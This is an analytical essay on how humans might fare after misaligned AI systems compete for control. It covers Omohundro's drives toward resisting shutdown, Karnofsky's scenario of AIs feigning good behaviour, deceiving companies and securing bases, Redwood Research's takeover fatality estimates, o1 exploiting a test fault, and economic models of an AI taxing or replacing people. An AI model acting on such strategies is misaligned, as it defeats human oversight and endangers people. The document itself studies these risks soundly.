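If rival systems manage to bind themselves permanently, people may face a single power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" whose robotic police would punish anyone taking more than their share. Consensus-1 would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though three AI systems with different goals created it and none of them had defeated the others.

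While the rivals are separate, people can sometimes use one against another. A government that distrusts its own AI might get a warning from a competitor's system, or switch to a different supplier. The rivals also have to spend some of their resources defending themselves. A looser agreement, in which each system kept its own computers and could still withdraw, might preserve some of these opportunities, but the leader could still break its promises once it became strong enough.

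A merger that solved that problem would remove the opportunities. The parties' goals could still affect what happened to people, because the new system would have to respect those goals. In the three-way deal, people keep the Earth and a quarter of space because Elara-3 bargains for them. In *AI 2027*, neither of the systems that design Consensus-1 has human survival as a goal, so the merger leaves people no better off than if one of the two had won.

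## Whether people would be in the winner's way

An AI system that had defeated its rivals could act against people without disliking them. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because almost any goal gives an advanced system the same few tendencies unless its designers counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, describes how the robot would behave once it was powerful enough. It would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could play no more chess once unplugged. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and take energy and materials regardless of whom this hurt.

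People could also interfere with such a system by changing its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. Judged by the agent's original goal, that would be worse than a shutdown, because an agent that had been shut down would not burn books. He therefore expects systems to protect their goals as well as themselves, and to treat any barrier their designers put up as a problem to solve.

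Bostrom extended the argument in 2012 to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (his orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Even a modest goal might not make it safe, because after making the 32 paperclips it wanted, a system could go on using resources to check that there really were 32. A system that cared only about its home planet could still use distant stars to power its planning or to build defences. A system that calculates the digits of pi could cooperate with people for years, then turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits that way.

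According to Steven Adler's review, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill everyone and the ability to do it, and so it would. Their claim doesn't apply to today's systems or to a future in which AI progress stops short of superintelligence.

Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives his reasons. Living things contain energy that a system could burn to speed up whatever it was doing. The system might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would then freeze, killing people the system had never touched. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

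### The threat of a new rival

People can switch off an AI system, or occupy land it wants, at any stage of a contest. Their ability to build a new rival matters mainly after one system has won. While several systems are still competing, one more developer adds little to the danger each one faces. Once one system has defeated the rest, people are the only ones on Earth who could build another competitor as strong as the winner, which would give it a new reason to worry about them.

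Soares accepts that people alone might have no chance against a superintelligence. But he thinks the winner would still find it easier to kill them than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever they built next. He thinks killing them would also be easier than monitoring everybody, because people would try to get around the monitoring.

However, people can't build a superintelligence without chips, electricity and large data centres. A winner could take these away and leave the people alive. It would have to watch for hidden chips, as governments do in the story about Elara-3, but it would have far more control over the world than those governments. One commenter on Soares's essay adds that the winner could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, since running them would take little energy compared with what a human body uses. If so, the possibility of a new rival is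 a reason to restrict people but a much weaker reason to kill them.

### Whether most goals lead to conflict

The argument depends on the claim that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Counting outcomes is one way to make this claim precise. Suppose a system can end up in one of five situations: one if people switch it off, and any of the other four if it stays on. If its preferences are random, its favourite is one of those four 80% of the time. If staying on could lead to 99 situations and being switched off to only one, it would want to stay on 99% of the time.

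These percentages depend on how the possibilities are divided. The world could go on in many different ways after people switched the system off, and counting each one separately would give a much lower figure. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They train systems to do particular things, and although training may go wrong, nobody has shown that its mistakes are spread evenly over all possible goals.

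A system can prefer to stay on without planning to attack people. If it wants to keep its options open, it might avoid a war, since it couldn't undo the deaths and might later want something from the people it had killed. To conclude that a system that wants resources would seize everything, we need further assumptions about how much it wants and how easily it can get it.

Bostrom makes some of these qualifications himself. His reason for expecting a system to protect itself applies to goals that extend into the future, so a system that cared only about finishing today's translation would gain little from surviving until next year. He also says that a system without easy ways to acquire and use resources may not find it worthwhile to collect more. Rivals of similar strength might also have already taken what was available. But a secure winner with advanced technology would face neither of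 the last two limits, so those limits would protect people much less after a victory than before it.

Omohundro has another reason to expect powerful systems to pursue clear goals efficiently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, and others can exploit such inconsistencies. He expects a system to remove them if it can modify itself. But a system can consistently prefer to leave people alone, and nobody could exploit that preference. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anybody who would exploit them. A winner with no rivals would be in roughly that position.

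Yudkowsky doubts that modest systems would last. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an OpenAI system that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody, which leads OpenAI to regard it as a failure and build another. He thinks developers will keep choosing harder-working systems because they are more profitable, and that even a lazy system might build an energetic successor to save itself effort.

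This is a good reason to expect companies to build persistent systems, but a weaker reason to expect systems with unlimited goals, because a customer who wants a hard problem solved doesn't usually want the system to continue afterwards. Training that rewards persistence could still produce broader goals as well.

### Persistence in current models

Yudkowsky's own evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. In one computer-security challenge, the model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model investigated, found another fault in the test setup and used it to get the text.

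He traces this behaviour to training. OpenAI rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and o1 learned to notice its mistakes and try other approaches. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn but has no feelings about the game. A version that let its opponent have a pawn or two when it was sure to win would be harder to build, because somebody would have to add that behaviour.

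The o1 test is only limited evidence about conflict with people, because the obstacle was a broken program and the model was still doing the task OpenAI had set it. OpenAI reported that its test infrastructure remained secure. A model might work around technical faults and still obey a person who told it to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted against a real company. But it didn't involve a system that had secured its own position and was deciding what to do with people. Models that depend on their developers for all their chips might also behave very differently from a system that no longer does.

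### Strength in numbers

If an AI system did come into conflict with people, it might not need to be cleverer than they are to win. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and considers whether they would succeed if each were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely.

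Karnofsky's figures are an illustration based on an earlier report about future AI. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

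The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed a thousand times as much, there would be about 300,000 copies at the start. That would still be a large organisation, but it would no longer be comparable to humanity in size. The copies would also have to coordinate, and the mixed results when language models played against themselves are a reason to doubt that they would.

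People's main advantage would be that they could shut down the data centres. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would therefore behave well at first, and people would spread them through businesses and armies because they were useful. Meanwhile, the systems would look for a safe base. They might recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers, or deceive a company about what its computers were doing. Once they had a base, they could build up weapons and robots until attacking them became too dangerous.

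Karnofsky doesn't think competition between AI developers would prevent this. If the systems cared more about defeating people than about defeating each other, the outcome would depend on the combined strength of all the AIs relative to that of people. He suggests that systems people relied on for defence might join the other side. The AIs would then be cooperating rather than one eliminating the rest, which would require them to solve the problems of trust that make agreements between rivals difficult.

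### Fighting people or bargaining with them

Fearon's reasons why rational rivals go to war also apply to conflict between people and AI systems. People would find it hard to measure a system's strength, and the system might hide it. Karnofsky compares the systems to a population that doesn't attack its government until it sees a real chance of winning. People might get some warning, but he thinks peace could still turn to fighting quickly.

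Neither the system nor people could easily bind themselves to an agreement. The system might ignore it once people could no longer switch the system off, and a new government might shut the system down even if the previous one had agreed not to. Each side would therefore have a reason to act against the other first.

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one way a system might make a threat believable. It could change its own goals so that it valued retaliating against anyone who harmed it, even when retaliating left it worse off, and then show its opponents the change. This might deter an attack, but only if people could check the system's goals. If they could do that reliably, they would also have a better chance of correcting those goals.

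Some systems would be more willing than others to make a deal with people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observes that an impatient system has less to gain from taking over, especially if most of what it wants would have lost its value by the time it won. It might prefer a smaller gain now. A patient system could wait until people had nothing left to bargain with.

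People's ability to cause trouble would shrink as the winner became more secure. In the comments on Soares's essay, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion. He finds it more plausible that a weak AI would kill most people, either to carry out threats meant to make governments back down or because it had no other reliable way to stop people from resisting.

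Redwood Research likewise expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people during a takeover. It says a winner without complete control might kill many people afterwards to protect its position, although sparing them could help it keep human allies for a while. Failed attempts by other systems could cause many deaths before any system won.

### What sparing people would cost

A secure winner could still want the things people use, but people use very little compared with what is available in space. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A system that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up only that much light by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing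 food for them takes far more.

The winner might lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Christiano thinks pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth are more likely than a Dyson sphere to make the Earth uninhabitable. He guesses that keeping the planet fit for people would delay the system's expansion by about a month. Redwood Research also expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year, and expects the system to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

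The system would need even fewer resources if it protected the people but not the planet. It might boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters. It could also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, which Redwood Research thinks might take about a trillionth of its resources. People spared in these ways might have nothing they would recognise as their old lives.

Yudkowsky replies that the winner would still be giving something up, however small the amount. He compares it to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose wealth he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, but Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to, since he could spend it on something he wants. The stranger couldn't expect to get $77 by selling him a biscuit either, because Arnault could buy one for less elsewhere.

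The reply is convincing about a winner that cares nothing for people. The size of the solar system wouldn't protect them from it. Redwood Research agrees that if such a system had effectively all the power, and nobody else gave it a reason to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. But most billionaires do spend small amounts on things that bring them no profit. Because the solar system is so large, a winner with even a slight wish to keep people alive could do so with a tiny share of its resources.

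### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano thinks this is the main question, and that Soares's essay passes over it. He argues that humanity would be willing to spend far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year, by his estimate) on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He expects AI systems to have similarly messy preferences, because their goals come from an untidy training process. An AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that built it, and he says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify being confident that it wouldn't.

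Soares answers that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks a system is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like people, but it might satisfy that preference with beings it designed itself. Similarly, people who want to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals and end up with something very different from what they started with.

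*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the related objection that an AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind. It may behave that way for reasons unrelated to people's welfare. In that case, it would stop helping them once it had other ways to get what it wanted.

One reader of Redwood Research's notes gives an example of an AI with slight concern for people. It loses one point for every living person it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from using eight million stars, so it would accept a long delay to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star, because it would gain 990 more points by using the star itself. People would survive with almost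 none of the universe. The reader thinks training has only about a 1% chance of producing preferences like these.

The winner might also spare people because somebody else wanted it to. Redwood Research suggests that aliens who cared about people might later reward the AI for keeping people alive. This would matter only if such aliens existed and the AI expected to deal with them. The same reader sees a 5 to 10% chance that the AI would have a motive to spare people because of future trade with aliens or related reasoning about what aliens would want. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't consider this normal survival.

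Redwood Research is more optimistic than its reader. It gives an 85% chance that a misaligned winner would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to protect them. The system might be too impatient to accept any delay, or it might care so little about protecting people that it never got round to it. It might also be in an industrial race with other systems that it would risk losing if it slowed down. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to prevent most deaths from industrial growth.

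Other causes of death raise the overall estimate. If misaligned AI takes over, Redwood Research puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for 15 percentage points of this, the takeover itself for about 5, and an AI that actively wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, for about 4. In the other 75% of cases, Redwood expects about 35% of people to die on average. Across all cases, the expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity. Redwood describes the notes these figures come from as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and the figures are personal guesses. They mainly show how someone can expect a takeover to be catastrophic without expecting it to kill everybody.

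Christiano also put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover nearer to 50% than to 99%. He thinks the most likely reason for people to die out after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days would hardly reduce the total that the systems could eventually gain, but a system that delayed could lose a large share of it to faster rivals. Because of that risk, a system that would otherwise spare people might not do so.

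Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is right, the winner would soon have no rivals, and people's survival would depend mostly on whether it cared about them. If the contest lasted longer, people might die because they were in the way of systems that were still competing.

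## Whether the winner would still need people

An AI system that defeated all its rivals tomorrow would still depend on people to run power stations, replace broken parts in data centres, mine ores and make chips. If they all died, the system would lose power before long and could not replace its hardware as it wore out. It would have to keep many people alive and working until machines could do that work, however strong its reasons for acting against them.

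Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans had died. Such a population would need robots to repair buildings and power lines. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations for them. More efficient code would let it run more copies on its existing chips, but those gains would eventually run out. Later it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with heat and pollution from its own factories.

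In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

### Good brains and bad hands

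Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good minds, so a capable enough AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades with little repair.

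Writing about robots has made Lee expect delays. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no obvious breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly all of them.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder agrees with Cotra that minds are the bottleneck. A machine can do skilled physical work if something competent controls it. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch.

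Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. But it would do only about $5,000 worth of work a week, so a robot that broke beyond repair after one week would earn back a sixth of its price. If a $1,000 repair each week kept it working, the robot would still be very profitable, but somebody would have to do the repairs. Lee expects people to keep such jobs for a long time, with machines doing 95 to 99% of the work.

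Some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable system could work much of it out by experiment. A winning system could also keep the workers, who are gone in Lee's example, and watch them for as long as it needed to.

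### An economy that builds its own workers

Once robots were good enough, they could help make more robots. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy with such robots could grow. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

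Today a company gains little from building a factory it can't staff. If factories could also produce their own workers, the economy could put most of its output into further growth. Using American figures for 402 industries in 2017, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months. These figures assume no new technology beyond AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost.

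The economy would first have to build the right machines. In Binder's model of this stage, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. This growth could continue for a while even if a few tasks still required people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

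*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of Binder's calculation, finds that even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, output could double in just over two years. One reader argues in the comments that advanced chips could still be the bottleneck, because chip-making is very complex and expands slowly. The reply is that chip-making needs only a small share of the total machinery, so the economy could expand it early, but that the analysis had not examined this in detail.

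On a slower path, manufacturers might make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double production every year after that. They would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. A robot that never rested would work over four times as many hours as a person, so 10 million of them might replace about 40 million workers if the robots were as skilled as people and didn't wear out. This fits Cotra's forecast of ten years fairly well, but only if today's robots count as the start of the trend, which Lee denies. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million reliable robots.

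Faster research could produce the prototype sooner. If AI produced a century of technology in a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, robot designs would improve quickly too. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. In either case, people would still have to build the first laboratories and factories.

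### While the winner still needs workers

Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, which is about 1% of humanity at most. Those workers also need food, housing and medical care, but even if supporting them took ten times as many people, the winner would not need most of humanity.

It could also manage with less skilled workers. Cotra and Lee discuss having people wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He still expects the AI to need tens of millions of people, because the work is so scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there fails, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people would be enough if there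 were also millions of robots.

The number of workers the winner needed would affect how much power people had. Tens of millions of workers could cripple the winner by stopping work together, if they knew what was happening and could organise. A few thousand could do so only if the winner couldn't find replacements among the billions of others. Cotra notes that once so few are enough, a small group helping willingly or under threat could support an AI takeover. She also thinks AI systems might control the world securely while still relying on people for some physical tasks.

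A winner in this position would have good reason to keep the economy running and use part of what it produces to build robots. People might notice little change at first. The winner would gain nothing by treating its workers so badly that they couldn't work, but it could still plan to replace them.

### Four reasons to hold back

Economists have long studied why rulers and bandits don't take everything from people weaker than themselves. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) applies their explanations to a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, it wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

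**Sanctions.** Suppose governments can still fine the system, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. Stealing zinc would be cheaper for the system than buying it, but buying it is better than stealing it and being punished. The threat works only if people would carry it out. If people would lose 8 units from a theft and 5 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the system buys its zinc. If they would lose only 3 from the theft, they will let it go, and the system will steal. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

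**Rivals.** A stronger system could ignore sanctions but might have equally strong neighbours, each in control of its own territory. If it took everything, people would move some of their production to a neighbour that took less, so it may do better by taking only part of what they produce each year. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This market works only if at least one neighbour takes less, and it fails if the systems agree to stop people moving. If the systems merged, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, people would have no neighbour to move to.

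If a single system has won, it is a monopolist, and people can neither punish it nor leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has a stake in how much its people produce. If the system takes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce much next year, whereas it can collect a tax indefinitely if it leaves them enough to make work worthwhile.

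The choice depends on the system's patience, which Thompson measures with a discount factor, d. A system with d = 0.9 values ten units next year as much as nine units now. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later year after doing so, and T the yearly tax. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d), and taking everything is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The system taxes people if

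d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose people produce 10 units a year and need 6 of them to live and keep working. The system can take all 10 once and then get 1 a year, or it can collect 4 every year. It will choose to tax them if d is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. If d is 0.8, taxing is worth 20 and taking everything is worth 14. If d is 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything is worth 11. The same formula applies to a system with rivals, except that T is then the amount it can take without driving people away.

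Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against building AI that cares only about the near future, although other researchers have suggested that such AI might be less likely to seek power. Both views could be right, since a short-sighted system might be less likely to take over but more destructive if it did.

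People could survive under Thompson's monopolist and still live badly. He accepts that it might enslave them, and argues that it would then provide food, education and healthcare if these increased production. It might also promise a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. But he treats humanity as a single producer, and a ruler interested only in output would have no reason to support individuals too old or ill to work again, unless neglecting them made others work less.

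Thompson's last case is a system that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many systems have weak claims on the same people, so future taxes are worth nothing to it. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, because the system would steal any surplus. A system that wants more has to extend credit, paying first and waiting for the goods.

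Suppose the system would gain 5 units by buying zinc from people and 4 by ignoring them and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values goods delivered later at 4/5 or more of their value today. Otherwise it will leave people to live at subsistence. People don't need to organise a strike, because each person already has a reason not to produce things that the system will steal. But a system strong enough to defeat all others might force people to produce a surplus, or take back its payment after receiving the goods.

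Thompson concludes that people would face the worst outcome only if they could neither punish the system nor flee, and the system was impatient. That would make catastrophe much less likely than many writers on AI risk suppose. But his argument depends on the system wanting what people produce.

### When machines can do the same work

A monopolist has a reason to preserve human production only if it has no better use for the land, energy and materials that people use. Thompson argues in a footnote that even if the system could make zinc better than people can, its computing power might be worth more designing spacecraft or tiny machines, so it would leave the zinc to people.

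His monopolist can trade with people, tax them or take everything, but it can't replace them. The following extension is not in Thompson's paper. Suppose the system can pay a one-time cost K to replace people with machines, which then bring it R a year from the next year on, using the land and materials that people used before. Replacing people is worth −K + dR/(1 − d), which is more than taxing them if

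d > (T + K)/(R + K).

With K = 20, R = 6 and the same tax of 4, the threshold is 24/26, or about 0.92. A system with d = 0.8 would still tax people, but one with d = 0.95 would replace them because it would value the extra 2 units a year enough to pay the initial cost. If the system also seized the 10 units people had produced in the year it replaced them, the threshold would fall to about 0.88.

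| Cost of replacing people | Yearly return from machines | Values of d at which the system taxes people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.67 or more |
| 20 | 6 | 0.67 to 0.92 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 12 | None |

Patience protects people only up to a threshold. A threshold of 0.92 means valuing next year's gains about 8% less than this year's, and a system with no natural lifespan might discount the future much less than that. Thompson's reason for expecting the system to tax people would then be a reason to expect it to replace them. In the last row, the system either takes everything or replaces people, however patient it is.

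This could happen even if the machines were no more productive than people. In the example, people produce 10 units but use 6, leaving 4 for the system. Machines that also produced 10 but needed only 4 for power and repairs would leave the system 6.

If the machines could run in a desert or on an asteroid that nobody was using, the system could build them and still tax people. It would replace people only where they used something the machines needed.

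The cost of replacing people is also likely to change over time. No robots can do all the necessary work today, so K is effectively infinite, and even a very patient system would need people. As robots improved, K would fall and R would rise. A patient system could use the taxes it collected in the meantime to pay for the robots.

Thompson briefly considers a system that doesn't depend on people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though its industry might harm people as a side effect. He thinks they could pay it to cause less harm, and argues that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need something the system wanted and couldn't more easily make or take for itself.

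### Comparative advantage and a wage to live on

Thompson's footnote relies on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo described in the early nineteenth century. It explains why two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common version of the argument, in which an AI would be to people as people are to ants but might still trade with people because its own time would have other uses.

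Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 units of software or produce 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can write 1 unit of software or produce 1 kilogram of zinc. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up 10 units of software for every kilogram of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only 1. If the person makes zinc and sells it to the machine for 5 units of software a kilogram, both are better off than if they didn't trade.

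The machine's owner won't pay more for the zinc than it would cost to make with the machine. A person's hour of work saves a hundredth of a machine-hour, so if a machine-hour costs $2, nobody will pay the person more than 2 cents an hour. If a day's food costs $2, the person would have to work 100 hours to buy it. If machines became ten times cheaper and food didn't, it would take 1,000 hours. Both sides would still gain from trading at those wages, but nobody could live on them.

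Comparative advantage calculations that compare only hours of work leave out the land and energy a person needs. Suppose a worker makes zinc worth $10 a day and eats food grown on land that could earn $15 a day with solar panels. A worker who owned the land could rent it out and buy food with the money. If the AI system owned the land, or could take it, the system would gain more by covering it with panels than by using it to feed the worker.

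Horses had much the same problem when tractors arrived. A horse could still pull a plough as well as before, so in principle its owner could have kept exchanging its work for hay. But the tractor lowered the value of that work below the cost of keeping the horse, and farmers could grow something more profitable than horse feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Binder notes that Leontief expected machines to displace human workers in the same way.

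Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own farms and factories, vote, and learn new trades, and these differences could protect them. If people kept their property, they could live on rent and dividends even if nobody would pay for their work. A winning system that didn't respect property would remove this protection. Some horses survived because people enjoyed riding and racing them, and a winner that cared about people a little might likewise keep them even if it didn't need them.

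### Wages after full automation

Economists who study full automation usually assume that markets and property survive it. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, though some of it may take a lot of computing power. In his model, the economy can't keep growing unless "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, grows too, so computers eventually do all of that work. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality.

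In either kind of work, nobody pays a person more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. This limit applies even to supplementary work, because employers would automate it too if wages rose high enough. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and computers supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. When computers supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1%, even if their wages haven't fallen.

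In this model, Ricardo's principle doesn't mean that any bottleneck work is left for people. If people specialised in growing food while computers did everything else, the supply of food would stay fixed as the rest of the economy grew. Restrepo compares the computers to a very large country trading with a small one. The large country makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives figures that show how low the limit could be. On its central estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, could do the mental work of more than a hundred people. If the server lasted five years, it would cost less than $850 a year for each person's worth of work, before electricity. The estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain is extremely uncertain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

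A wage of $850 might buy much more than it does now, because automation would make many goods cheaper. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as they did before AI, because if they were offered less, they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. Some workers could still be worse off.

He acknowledges that this argument fails if land, energy or other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them with the automated economy. He argues that the combined income from wages and such resources still couldn't fall, and that people own the resources. But people who own none could still lose income. An AI system that had won a contest for control could also refuse to let people have the zone's land.

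Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about wages. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can get, automation eventually covers all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. As long as some tasks still need people, wages can recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within 5, output grows ten times as fast as it would otherwise. Slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

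These results may differ partly because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that had no automation of this kind, whereas Korinek and Suh follow wages as automation proceeds. Workers could gain in the early stages and then lose much of that gain at the end. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar point in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation, since wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

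The change might also take a long time. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that employing people to do these tasks would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. A winning AI system would then have a reason to keep people working long after it could technically replace them.

They also question Restrepo's assumption that workers would receive the market value of what they produce. The owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to change how the economy distributes income. A winning AI system would be even more powerful. If it controlled the computers and no government could constrain it, it could pay people less than the market value of their work, or nothing.

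## Whether people fare better with one system or several

If a single AI system wins, what happens to people depends on that system's goals. If several survive, some might take people's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several systems. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single winner would then have a 10% chance of being on people's side, while among a large number of survivors, about one in ten would be.

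If each of 20 systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. But one aligned system among 20 might be too weak to protect anybody, so the last column of the table gives the chance that at least five, a quarter of the total, are aligned.

| Chance that each system is aligned | A single winner is aligned | At least 1 of 20 is aligned | At least 5 of 20 are aligned |
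|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | 37% |
| 30% | 30% | Over 99% | 76% |

If people need only one ally, they do better with several systems in every row. If they need five, they do better with a single winner when alignment is rare and with several systems when it is more common.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could have influence even with few allies by joining coalitions, as small states do. If the misaligned systems split into two equally strong camps, a single aligned system could offer its support to whichever camp agreed to leave people alone. It would have no such influence if the misaligned systems made a pact with one another.

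### Shared flaws and careless developers

These figures assume that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. Carlsmith doubts that this would be quite true, because all developers face the same alignment problem, which may turn out to be easy or hard for everyone. If one training method determined whether all 20 systems were aligned, either all of them or none would be, and the chance of having an ally would fall back to 10%. If this case and full independence were equally likely, the chance would be about 49%.

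*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if advanced systems are very similar, the alignment of the first will largely determine the alignment of the rest. Developers who are behind already copy the leaders' methods and train on their output, which makes systems more similar. But owners also retrain models for their own purposes, and some retrained copies could lose the original's good goals.

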